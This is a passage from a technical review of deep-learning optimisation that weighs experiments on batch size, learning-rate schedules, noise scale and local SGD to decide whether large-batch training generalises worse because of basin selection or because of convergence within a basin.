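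The edge of stability could also explain the third observation. Sharpness levels off at a lower value with small batches, so two runs can come to differ greatly in sharpness without a barrier between them. The threshold is also ambiguous, because the runs differed in the number of updates as well as in noise. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs contain 10,000 updates at a batch size of 500 but only 1,000 at a batch size of 5,000.

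### Small batches first, then large

Keskar and colleagues also tested switching from small to large batches. They trained a network for 100 epochs with a batch size of 256 and saved the weights after every epoch. From each saved point, they trained for another 100 epochs with the large batch. If the small-batch phase had lasted only a few epochs, the final network was still sharp and generalised no better. After a longer small-batch phase, test accuracy rose and sharpness fell. They concluded that small-batch training had by then found a flat minimum, and that the large batch could converge to it.

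Both explanations predict this result. Large-batch training has little noise and, in this experiment, few updates, so it mostly moves the weights down to the part of the basin floor below them. The weights would therefore stay in a better basin if the small batches had selected one, or finish near a better place in the same basin if the small batches had moved them there.

The number of updates is again a complication, because a longer small-batch phase may have helped simply by training the network more. On CIFAR-10, an epoch with a batch size of 256 has 195 updates, so six epochs contain more updates than the whole large-batch phase.

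### Large batches first, then small

Switching from large batches to small ones is more informative than the reverse. If large batches harm generalisation by leaving the weights in a poor basin, a later switch to small batches should not undo the harm unless the weights leave that basin.

*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* describes such a test with AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained it without momentum, batch normalisation or dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. They made 25,000 updates with a batch size of 1,000 (500 epochs), then another 25,000 with a batch size of 32 (16 epochs). They kept the learning rate constant, so the noise scale rose about 31-fold at the switch.

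Training and test loss both jumped after the switch and accuracy fell, but by the end accuracy was about one percentage point higher than before the switch. A jump in loss does not by itself show a change of basin, and there was no loss barrier on the straight line between the two solutions. The researchers propose that the noise first drove the weights up the steep walls of the basin, and that the weights then settled further inside the same low-loss region.

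The second phase started from the weights that the large-batch phase had reached after 500 epochs. This avoids the barriers that usually separate independently trained networks, but it also limits the conclusion. The experiment shows that small batches can improve a solution without leaving its basin, but not that they would have reached that basin from random weights or that a better one was out of reach. The paper concludes that the gap does not arise because small batches find a different, better and wider basin, but one network and a one-point gain are not enough to support this. A control run that continued with a batch size of 1,000 would also be needed to show that the gain came from the smaller batch and not simply from more updates.

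### Matching the number of updates

Hoffer and colleagues thought that large-batch runs make too few updates. To test this, they used a large batch of 4,096 and a small batch of 128 (256 for one network), and added three corrections one after another.

The first was a higher learning rate. The random part of a single update has a variance proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so they raised η in proportion to the square root of B. A batch 32 times larger therefore had a learning rate about 5.7 times higher. They also shortened very long gradients in the first few updates to keep training from diverging.

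The second was ghost batch normalisation, which splits the large batch into groups of 128 and normalises each group separately, as if it were a small batch.

The third was to match the number of updates. A run with batches 32 times larger lasted 32 times as many epochs, and each stage of the learning-rate schedule was extended by the same factor.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | With higher learning rate | With ghost normalisation too | With matched updates too |
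|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.40% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.10% | 88.60% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.50% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

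With all three corrections, the large batch did as well as the small one or better, except on the wide ResNet, where it was 0.13 points worse. On ResNet-44, the first two corrections closed about two-thirds of the gap without any extra updates, so a shortage of updates was only part of the problem there.

They also found that if they kept the high learning rate after the validation error had stopped improving, the error fell further when they lowered the rate. This suggests that the weights were still moving in a useful way during the plateau, but the experiment did not test whether they were crossing between basins or moving within one.

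### Matching the noise

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, closed the generalisation gap between small and large batches while keeping the number of epochs fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, which takes about 450,000 updates with a batch size of 256 and about 14,000 with 8,192. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, from 0.1 to 3.2.

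The linear rule, which raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, assumes that the gradient hardly changes over several small-batch updates. In that case, one update with 8,192 images and a learning rate of 3.2 moves the weights to nearly the same place as 32 updates with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. The assumption fails at the start of training, when the gradient changes quickly, so "Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD" used a warm-up that raised the learning rate gradually.

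| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Error on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | None | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Five epochs at 0.1, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Gradual rise over five epochs | 23.74% |

With a gradual warm-up, the large batch's validation error was within 0.14 points of the small batch's. Without warm-up, its validation error was about 1.2 points higher than the small batch's, but its training error was also about 2.1 points higher. The large-batch network had therefore fitted its training data less well, rather than reaching an equally low training loss and generalising worse. Both errors also rose with batches of 16,384 or more, so those networks had the same problem.

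The square-root rule worked for Hoffer and colleagues but failed on ImageNet, and a rough calculation shows why. If the random parts of n updates added up, their total variance would be proportional to nη²/B. When two runs make the same number of updates, keeping this total constant requires η to grow with the square root of B. When they train for the same number of epochs, n is proportional to 1/B, so η has to grow in proportion to B. With the square-root rule and equal epochs, a run with a batch 32 times larger therefore gets only 1/32 of the total variance.

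The linear rule also gives the large-batch and small-batch runs the same noise scale η/B, so the ImageNet result is not evidence against noise as a cause of good generalisation. The result does refute the idea that large-batch training generalises badly just because it makes fewer updates.

The linear rule eventually fails because a high learning rate makes training unstable. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet was difficult to scale beyond a batch size of about 2,000 because training diverged at the higher learning rates. On ImageNet, Goyal and colleagues found that ResNet-50 diverged beyond a batch size of 65,536. Linear stability explains why there must be a limit, since the highest sharpness at which plain gradient descent is stable falls from 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 to 0.625 at 3.2. Momentum changes these numbers but not the trend. Eventually,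 the rule calls for a learning rate so high that no region the network can reach is flat enough for stable training.

### Tuning every batch size separately

A rule for the learning rate can favour the batch size on which it was first tuned. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, avoided this by tuning the settings separately for each batch size. They usually tried 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum and, where they used one, decay schedule. They trained 168,160 models on seven image and text data sets.

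One study measured how many updates a network needed to reach a chosen validation error. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of updates. Beyond some point the reduction shrank, and eventually larger batches did not reduce the number further. The batch sizes at which these changes occurred varied greatly between networks and data sets. The best learning rate did not consistently follow either the linear or the square-root rule.

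"Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training" (Shallue et al., 2019) found no evidence that larger batches worsen performance on new data, and attributed much of the earlier disagreement to differences in training budgets and tuning. Large batches did better with a fixed number of updates because they processed more data, while small batches did better with a fixed number of epochs because they made more updates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers trained models until more training brought almost no improvement, which took millions of updates with small batches or thousands of epochs with large ones. The remaining differences between batch sizes were very small.

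Shallue and colleagues also criticised the design of the original comparison. Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, and had presumably computed the batch normalisation statistics over the whole batch. Each image's loss would then depend on the other images in its batch, so the small-batch and large-batch runs may have minimised different loss functions. Keskar and colleagues had themselves found that randomly altering the training images removed most of the gap. With these alterations, the large batch beat the small one by 0.4 and 2.8 points on the two deep networks and trailed by 1.1 and 1.5 points on the two shallow ones, although the large-batch solutions were still sharp.

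The tuning study compared batch sizes against a goal for the validation error, so it cannot show differences between them below that goal. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet the goal was 25%, while Goyal and colleagues reached 23.6%. Two batch sizes could both meet the goal and still differ by a percentage point in their best error.

One result is also consistent with the idea that the noise of small batches reduces overfitting, and that large batches need some other form of regularisation to replace it. With batches above 16,384, ResNet-50 met the goal only with label smoothing, which trains the network to give a small probability to the wrong classes. Label smoothing reduced the error by up to one point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. A stronger penalty on large weights and random noise added to the gradients did not help.

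### The best amount of noise

If noise helps, there should be a best amount of it. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for this amount. They defined the noise scale as

g = η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B

where N is the number of training examples. This definition includes N, which makes it possible to compare data sets of different sizes. It equals zero when the batch contains the whole training set. With momentum m, the approximate value becomes ηN/(B(1 − m)), so the common setting m = 0.9 makes the noise ten times stronger.

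In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 800 units was trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with a learning rate of 1 and no regularisation. After about 1,000 updates, a clear gap in test accuracy opened between training with batches of 30 and full-batch training. When the batch size was varied from 1 to 1,000, the network could not train with batches of about 10 images or fewer, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate size.

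If the best noise scale is constant, the formula predicts that doubling either the learning rate or the training set size should double the best batch size. In experiments, the best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the training set size above about 20,000 examples. It also rose with momentum, as predicted.

Smith and Le explain the peak with a trade-off between the depth and the width of a minimum. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a model gives to the training labels when averaged over all plausible weights. Near a minimum, its logarithm is approximately

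−C − ½ Σ ln(λᵢ/λ)

Here C is the total loss over all examples, including the penalty on large weights, λ is the strength of that penalty, and λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of C. If one minimum has half the curvature of another in 20 directions and is otherwise the same, the sum favours the flatter minimum by ½ × 20 × ln 2, or about 6.9. With 1,000 examples, the flatter minimum therefore has the higher evidence as long as its average loss is less than about 0.0069 higher. In their account, the gradient pulls the weights towards deep minima and the noise drives them towards wide ones, so an intermediate amount of noise works best.

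The measurements are stronger evidence that the noise scale matters than that this mechanism is the reason. In theories of escape over a barrier, the escape time depends on B/η, and in theories of drift along a valley floor, the strength of the drift depends on η/B. Either process could make the best batch size grow in proportion to the learning rate.

Smith and Le found no gap in linear models, which they attributed to linear models having no sharp minima to avoid. But the gap would also be absent if noise helped by moving the weights to flatter places along the floor of a basin, because moving along the floor of a linear model's loss changes neither its predictions on the training data nor the curvature. In Smith and Le's network, a penalty on large weights also made the gap much smaller, so regularisation could partly replace the effect of the noise, as label smoothing did on ImageNet.

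### Training without sampling noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the noise completely by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every update. Their baseline, a well-tuned SGD run with a batch size of 128, reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. Full-batch training with the same settings reached only 75.42%. They then changed the procedure step by step.

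| Training procedure | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many epochs, with a slower warm-up and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller groups of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

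Gradient clipping shortened any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length, which limited how far one update could move the weights. Full-batch training was prone to sudden spikes in the loss, and clipping reduced the damage without removing the spikes. With clipping, the network reached a training loss similar to that of SGD, but its test error was about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. About 18 points of the original 20-point difference in test error therefore came from poor optimisation. Only the remaining two points were a generalisation gap in the strict sense of a difference between networks that fit the training data equally well.

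The gradient penalty closed this last part. Earlier theoretical work had shown that SGD with finite steps behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(w) + (η/4) × average over batches of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²

Geiping and colleagues added this second term to the loss explicitly, using groups of images that stayed fixed during training. They calculated its gradient by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient a short step uphill, much as SAM does. Adding the same penalty to SGD brought no significant gain, which suggests that the penalty replaces something small batches already provide.

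In the earlier network with two weights and one example, the loss is ½(uv − 1)² and the squared length of its gradient is (uv − 1)²(u² + v²). The factor u² + v² is the sharpness at any solution (uv = 1). The penalty therefore pushes the weights towards flatter regions while some error remains. It is zero at every solution, so it cannot move the weights along the curve of solutions once the fit is perfect.

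The random flips and shifts of the training images still added noise to these runs. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set. The full-batch run was deterministic except for floating-point rounding. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and SGD with a retuned learning rate reached 90.07%.

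Random escapes from sharp basins are therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. They may still happen in ordinary SGD, because two procedures can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The full-batch weights could also have crossed a barrier during one of the loss spikes. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss in random directions around each solution and found a flatter landscape after clipping and the penalty, but such plots do not show whether a barrier separates the full-batch and SGD solutions.

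### Gaps that remain after tuning

Geiping and colleagues list several studies in which large batches still generalised worse after an extensive search for better settings, including one in which full-batch training never matched SGD even over long runs. Their own result suggests a reason, since they also found that tuning the learning rate and training for longer were not enough without clipping and the penalty.

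Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, also cite evidence that higher learning rates and longer training do not remove the gap at very large batch sizes. They propose a different cause, based on the matrix of a layer's outputs for one batch, which has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each example. As the batch grows, the smallest singular values of this matrix approach zero, so some combinations of examples become almost indistinguishable in the layer's outputs. Their theory predicts that small changes in these outputs then require large changes in the weights, which makes optimisation harder.

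For a random matrix with 1,000 rows, the smallest singular value is about √1000 − √100 = 21.6 with 100 examples and about √1000 − √900 = 1.6 with 900. Adding columns to such a matrix can never raise its smallest singular value, so the same network generally gives a smaller value on a larger batch. A low value in a large batch therefore doesn't show that large-batch training produced a worse network. The theory also assumes a linear network. If it is right, the cause lies in how well training optimises the loss and has little to do with the choice of basin.

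In a 2026 study of starting weights by Das and colleagues, a strong penalty on large weights made large-batch training as insensitive to the starting scale as small-batch training. This fits the idea that regularisation can replace noise.

### What the results imply for the two explanations

| Experiment | Basin selection | Convergence within a basin |
|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues: small batches, then large | Compatible, if the large batch stays in the better basin | Compatible, if the large batch stays near the better point |
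| *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*: large batches, then small | Does not explain the one-point gain | Explains the gain, since no barrier separates the solutions |
| Hoffer and colleagues: matched updates | Compatible, if the extra updates lead to a better basin | Compatible, if the short run stopped too soon |
| Goyal and colleagues: equal noise scale, fewer updates | Compatible, since equal noise should lead to similar basins | Compatible, but the number of updates alone is not the cause |
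| Shallue and colleagues: separate tuning | Leaves little for the choice of basin to explain | Leaves little for the position in a basin to explain |
| Smith and Le: a best noise scale | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Geiping and colleagues: no sampling noise | Random escapes are unnecessary | Compatible, since the penalty favours flatter places |

The AlexNet experiment is the strongest evidence here because it is the only one in the table that both measured a change in test accuracy and tested for a barrier between comparable solutions. It does not show how much better a small batch would do if used from the start. Finding out would take a third AlexNet, trained from the same random weights with a batch size of 32 throughout, for as many updates as the two phases together. If its accuracy were no higher than that of the switched network, the large-batch phase would have done no lasting harm.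 If it were clearly higher over several repeats, the early batch size would have had a lasting effect, and the choice of basin would be one possible reason.

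## Whether noise matters early or late in training

An experimenter can make training noisier at any stage of a run by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. A benefit from early noise alone suggests basin selection, while a benefit from late noise suggests convergence within a basin. As in other switching experiments, either conclusion needs a test for barriers, because early noise, for instance, can change what a network learns without moving it to another basin.

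### The order in which a network learns

The benefit of a high initial learning rate appears only after the rate is lowered. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from an initial rate of 0.1 or 0.01, and multiplied the rate by 0.2 at epochs 60, 120 and 150. Until epoch 60, the low-rate run did better on both training and validation images. The high-rate run overtook it after the first decay and reached a final validation accuracy of 90.41%, compared with 84.93% for the low-rate run.

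Li, Wei and Ma argue that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns different patterns. They proved this for a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data containing a simple, noisy pattern and an intricate, clean one. A straight boundary separates the classes in the simple pattern, but the network needs many examples to locate it. The intricate pattern has only three forms, which lie close together. The middle form has a different label from its neighbours, so no straight boundary can separate the classes, but a network can memorise the forms from a few examples. In the informal version of the result, 20% of the examples contain only the simple pattern, 20% contain only the intricate one, and 60% contain both.

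At a high learning rate, noise keeps changing which hidden units are active, so the network cannot learn the intricate pattern, which depends on a precise arrangement of active units. It first learns only the simple pattern, from the 80% of examples that contain it. After the rate falls, the active units hardly change, and the network learns the intricate pattern from the remaining 20%.

With a low learning rate, the network memorises the intricate pattern first, which is enough to classify every example that contains it. Those examples then have little further effect on the weights. Under logistic loss, an example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m measures how strongly the network favours the right answer. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5, about 75 times smaller. The network must then learn the simple pattern mainly from the 20% of examples without the intricate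 one, a quarter of the number available with a high learning rate.

In the formal theorem, the training set has only one example containing just the simple pattern for every two dimensions of that pattern, which is too few to locate the boundary. With 100 training examples per dimension, the test error after a high initial learning rate is about a tenth of the error after a low one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

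To test the idea on photographs, Li, Wei and Ma added a 7-by-7-pixel patch to the centre of CIFAR-10 images. The patch depended on the image's class and was easy to memorise but not linearly separable. About 20% of training images had only the photograph, 16% only the patch, and 64% both. They trained one network at a learning rate of 0.1, which they cut to 0.004 at epoch 30, and a second at 0.004 for all 60 epochs. They also trained a third at 0.004, but added random noise to the inputs of its hidden units and reduced that noise almost to zero after epoch 30.

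| Training procedure | Accuracy on the mixture with patches | Accuracy on images without patches |
|---|---|---|
| High rate, then low | 95.35% | 87.61% |
| Low rate throughout | 92.83% | 69.89% |
| Low rate with early noise | 94.43% | 81.36% |

The network with a low learning rate throughout learned the patch quickly, and the other two memorised it only after the rate or the noise had fallen. When Li, Wei and Ma trained on all 50,000 images without patches, a low rate gave about 83% accuracy and a high one 90%. With only 10,000 images, the figures were 65% and 76%. The low-rate network in the patch experiment reached 69.89%, little better than the one trained at a low rate on a fifth of the images without patches.

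In the patch experiment, the added noise recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the low learning rate. On unaltered CIFAR-10, it raised the low-rate run's accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65%, closing 86% of the gap to the high-rate run. Much of the benefit of a high rate therefore comes from randomness early in training rather than from longer steps. However, this noise was added to hidden units, not gradients, and the CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single trial.

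Training for longer at the low rate did not repair the damage within 60 epochs. Basin selection predicts this kind of lasting early effect, but the comparison measured accuracy, not loss barriers. A network that relies on the patch might be able to keep its patch detector and improve its use of the rest of the image without any rise in training loss. It would then fail to improve because the examples it already classifies correctly produce almost no gradient. Li, Wei and Ma consider non-convexity crucial, since a strongly convex problem has only one minimum, whatever path training takes. In Nakkiran's convex example, however, the early rate still matters because the runs stop before they reach the minimum.

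### The break-even point

The early learning rate also limits how sharp a region the run can enter. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, assumed that sharpness grows from the start of training until SGD begins to oscillate in the steepest direction. They called the first such moment the break-even point. For a training set much larger than the batch, SGD is stable in that direction as long as

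(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B ≤ 1

Here λ is the sharpness and s² is the variance of the curvature between individual examples. With the whole training set in each batch, the second term disappears and the limit is λ = 2/η, as in the linear stability condition. If η = 0.1 and s is ten times λ, the limit is 20 with the full training set, 10 with a batch size of 100, and 4 with a batch size of 25. A run with a higher learning rate or a smaller batch therefore reaches its break-even point at a lower sharpness.

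In experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 211.17 with 0.01. These values are close to 2 divided by the learning rate (20 and 200). The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance, which measures the noise in its strongest direction, peaked at 0.68 with the higher rate and 3.30 with the lower one. Both quantities peaked early, when training accuracy was near 60%. The pattern for gradient noise also held for BERT on MNLI and an image classifier on ImageNet.

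Jastrzębski and colleagues measured every network's total gradient variance with a batch size of 128, regardless of the batch size used to train it. The variance peaked at 5.56 for the network trained with batches of 10 and at 10.86 for the one trained with batches of 100. Small batches had led the weights to a region where gradients vary less between examples. The variance of a step's random error is proportional to the total gradient variance divided by the training batch size, so cutting the batch size tenfold made the error variance only about five times larger.

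Jastrzębski and colleagues left the link with generalisation to future work. They compared runs whose settings differed from the first step, so the peaks show the early effect of a high learning rate, but not what would remain of it after the rate changed. The sharpness limit of 2/η is not permanent, since it rises when the learning rate η is lowered. Runs that separate at the break-even point may still end in the same basin, as may runs that separate at the edge of stability.

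### Which region the initial rate leads to

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, looked for barriers as well as differences in accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate and then for another 200 at a low one. In a network with normalisation layers, the same step changes the direction of the weights less as they grow, so the effective learning rate falls. To prevent this, they kept the overall length of the weights constant.

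The outcome depended on the convergence threshold, the highest constant learning rate at which the network still fits its training data in the time allowed. Above it, the training loss levels off above zero. The best initial rates lay in a narrow range just above the threshold. Sadrtdinov and colleagues then trained copies of each network further at a range of low rates, and compared the copies trained at the lowest and highest of these rates.

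| Initial rate | First 200 epochs | Copies continued at the lowest and highest low rates |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the threshold | Training converges | Different accuracy, high barrier |
| Just above the threshold | Loss levels off | Equally high accuracy, no barrier |
| Further above | Loss levels off at a higher value | Accuracies differ, and a barrier in training error appears |
| Far above | Accuracy stays at random guessing | Far apart, barriers near their maximum |

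After training at an initial learning rate just above the threshold, the weights seem to bounce between the walls of a wide bowl with only good solutions on its floor. The lower rate used afterwards makes no difference to accuracy. Starting with the high rate matters a great deal, however, because training at the same low rates from the start gave poorer solutions. In the main experiments, averaging the weights from several successive epochs at the initial rate also gave a good solution, which was mostly connected to the others by a straight line.

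Most of the barriers in the table do not show whether the basin that generalises well is different from the one a low learning rate finds, because they are between copies that share an initial rate. The first row comes closest to showing this. A network converged at a very low rate, and a copy of it then continued at a much higher rate, still below the threshold. The copy's test accuracy rose, and a high barrier separated it from a copy that had stayed at a low rate. Learning rate, accuracy and basin changed together, as basin selection predicts. But as with full SAM runs, the change of basin may be a side effect and not the reason for the better accuracy.

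Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this jump to the catapult mechanism, which Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues named in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020). That paper analysed a class of networks whose training can be solved exactly, and found a sharp transition between low and high learning rates, with gradient descent converging to flatter minima at high rates. But the two-weight run with η = 0.25 returned to the curve it had left, so a catapult need not lead to another basin.

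Two further experiments suggest that the first learning rate matters less than the last high rate before training settles. In one, Sadrtdinov and colleagues held the rate constant near the threshold and trained until the training loss reached 0.001, for up to 20,000 epochs. Training now converged at some rates where 200 epochs had not been enough. These networks were about as accurate as those whose rate had dropped after 200 epochs, but they took far longer to train. Lowering the rate thus seems to be mainly a faster way to reach a solution about as good as the higher rate would eventually find.

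The other experiment started with a rate that was too high. Dropping straight to a low rate gave a worse network than starting just above the threshold. Adding 200 epochs just above the threshold before the drop restored almost all of the lost accuracy, presumably because the weights had not yet settled in any basin. This may be why practical schedules, which start high and fall gradually, work without a careful choice of the initial rate.

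The results held in a more ordinary setting, with momentum, a penalty on large weights and randomly altered images. The best initial learning rates were again just above the threshold, and accuracy there reached about 95%, as high as with a standard schedule. The threshold was harder to locate because the altered images kept the network from fitting its training data completely at low rates.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested which features the networks had learned, using artificial data with 16 features, each sufficient to classify an example. Testing one feature at a time, they found that networks trained at low initial learning rates learned a little of all 16 features and generalised poorly. Networks trained at rates just above the threshold relied on a few features, and continued to do so after the rate was lowered. On CIFAR-10, the same rates made networks rely most on image detail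 of medium fineness, rather than on background colour or coarse shapes. This partly conflicts with Li, Wei and Ma's account, in which a high rate favours patterns that are easy to fit, but in both studies the early rate influences which features a network uses.

### Machines that train separately late in a run

In ordinary large-batch training, K machines each compute a gradient on their own small batch and average the gradients at every step. In local SGD, each machine instead takes H steps on its own copy of the network before the machines average their weights. With H = 1 the two methods are the same. Engineers adopted local SGD because it lets the machines communicate less often.

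Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD*, found that local SGD could also close the large-batch generalisation gap if it started late. Their method, post-local SGD, trains with ordinary large batches until the first drop in the learning rate, then switches to local SGD. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 machines and 128 images per machine, and switched at epoch 150 of 300. Ordinary large-batch training matched the training curves of a single machine but reached only 92.48% test accuracy, while post-local SGD with H = 16 local steps matched the single machine's test accuracy at about 93%.

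The two large-batch runs differ only in the late phase, so early noise cannot explain the gain. Using local SGD from the beginning, with the same number of machines and steps, could make the loss harder to reduce. Lin and colleagues suggest that training should ideally switch to local SGD when the weights enter the "influence basin" of a minimum. In their account, the method improves a solution after the run has reached its basin.

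In *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023) attribute the better generalisation to the drift along the set of minima described earlier. They derive equations, for low learning rates, that describe this drift towards flatter points and the random movement that accompanies it. Taking more local steps strengthens the drift but leaves the random movement unchanged.

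A rough calculation shows why. With 16 machines and 128 images each, the total batch is 2,048. While a machine trains alone, its noise variance is 16 times that of the large batch. The push along the valley grows with this variance and is the same on every machine, so averaging the weights preserves it. The machines' random errors are independent, so averaging cuts the variance of the wandering by a factor of 16, back to the large-batch level. The averaged network can therefore drift up to 16 times as fast as in large-batch training without wandering more. Each machine must train alone long enough for its swings across the valley to reach full size, which takes more steps at a lower learning rate and so requires a larger H.

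On this account, local SGD needs a low learning rate and a long enough run to beat ordinary SGD, and experiments supported both conditions. On CIFAR-10, its advantage disappeared at a learning rate of 1.6, and at 3.2, local SGD starting from random weights struggled to reduce the loss at all. At 0.32 it eventually beat ordinary SGD, even from random weights, although it was behind for the first few epochs. Gu and colleagues then used the best learning rate for ordinary SGD in the late phase, and local SGD improved test accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 with H = 750 and by 0.3 points on ImageNet with H = 26.

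Ordinary SGD generalises worse than Local SGD even when it is stopped early, at a higher training loss. So Local SGD's gain does not come just from reducing the training loss more slowly and fitting the data less closely.

With H = 750 and a total batch of 4,096, the machines need about 61 epochs to take 750 steps each, so they average their weights only about four times in the 250 epochs after the switch. Averaging the weights of networks on different sides of a barrier usually gives a poor network, so the machines must have stayed in one low-loss region while they trained alone. This agrees with the finding that copies of a well-trained network share a basin. It does not show whether ordinary SGD would have ended in the same region, but the low learning rate and shared starting point make that likely.

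Researchers had disagreed about when to switch from SGD to local SGD. Lin and colleagues recommended switching at the first drop in the learning rate. Ortiz and colleagues later found on ImageNet that this could hurt accuracy and that switching at the second drop was better, and they conjectured that the benefit is short-lived. Gu and colleagues argue that the best time depends on the schedule, because an early switch leaves the learning rate too high and a late one leaves too few steps. They suspect that the benefit faded in the ImageNet runs because H, the number of local steps between averaging, stayed the same after the next drop in the learning rate. In their own test, raising H at that point preserved the benefit.

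### Raising the batch size late in language models

Language models differ from small image classifiers because their training loss stays well above zero. Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AdamW to train LLaMA-2-style models with 93 and 170 million parameters on web text. After 20,480 steps, the larger model had a lower validation loss with batches of 7.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) than with batches of 0.49 million, but it had also processed 160 billion tokens rather than 10 billion.

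They moved each final network's weights in a random direction and plotted the loss along it. As their theory predicts, the curves were wider for networks trained with small batches and reached lower values for those trained with large batches.

Their theorem about several minima, a variant of the earlier formula for the odds between two, gives each basin i a free energy, and the lowest free energy wins in the long run:

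F_i = L_i + (τ/2) ln det H_i

Here L_i is the loss at the minimum, H_i is its Hessian, and τ is a temperature proportional to η/B. The probability of ending in the basin is proportional to exp(−F_i/τ). If one basin is 0.01 deeper and the other has half the curvature in ten directions, the odds in favour of the wider basin are 32 × exp(−0.01/τ). At τ = 0.005 they are 4.3 to 1. A batch four times larger lowers τ to 0.00125, and the odds become 93 to 1 in favour of the deeper basin.

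The formula describes basin selection, but Zhou and colleagues did not test for barriers between their runs. A plot of the loss in a random direction from one network cannot show whether a barrier separates it from another. The formula also applies only if the loss curves upwards in every direction around each minimum. On a valley floor, the Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue, so its determinant is zero and the free energy is undefined.

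The measurements fit convergence within a basin at least as well. The paper's own analysis of a single minimum shows how a large batch can reach a lower loss without going anywhere new. In a direction with curvature λ, noise with variance g/B keeps the weights jittering around the minimum, and the jitter raises the average loss by

ηg / [B(4 − 2ηλ)]

Multiplying the batch size by 16 divides this extra loss by 16, so a run that hovers 0.032 above the basin floor with a batch of 0.49 million tokens hovers only 0.002 above it with 7.8 million. The curve looks deeper with the larger batch because the weights lie lower in the same basin. The greater width with small batches can also arise within one basin, because small batches keep training at a lower sharpness.

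Tests of the learning rate gave consistent results. Dividing the rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the rate by four while multiplying the batch size by four all produced nearly the same loss curve. Each of these changes reduces η/B by a factor of 16. Dividing the rate by four alone gave a clearly different curve. These results confirm that the noise scale controls the loss late in training, but both explanations predict that.

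The loss curves came together no matter when in the run Zhou and colleagues raised the batch size. If noise early in training had chosen between basins of different depth, runs with different histories should have ended at different losses. The simplest reading is that the early batch size had no lasting effect on the validation loss, though the networks could still differ in other ways.

This suggests saving tokens by training with small batches first and raising the batch size late, when the loss has almost stopped falling. For the same number of training tokens, late increases gave a lower final loss than early ones. Starting with a batch size of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupling it in stages to 7.8 million gave nearly the same loss as using 7.8 million throughout, with about a quarter of the training tokens. The schedule also improved data efficiency for GPT-2 models, two other optimisers,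 and models of 270 and 530 million parameters.

Early in training, the main danger for these models was instability. Their sharpness was very high after the first update, then fell quickly. With a warm-up of only 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled, more severely at higher learning rates. Over most of the range tested, doubling the peak learning rate required doubling the warm-up length. Training with small batches still required a warm-up. Runs that avoided the instability showed no sign of depending on their early noise.

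### Whether early and late effects add up

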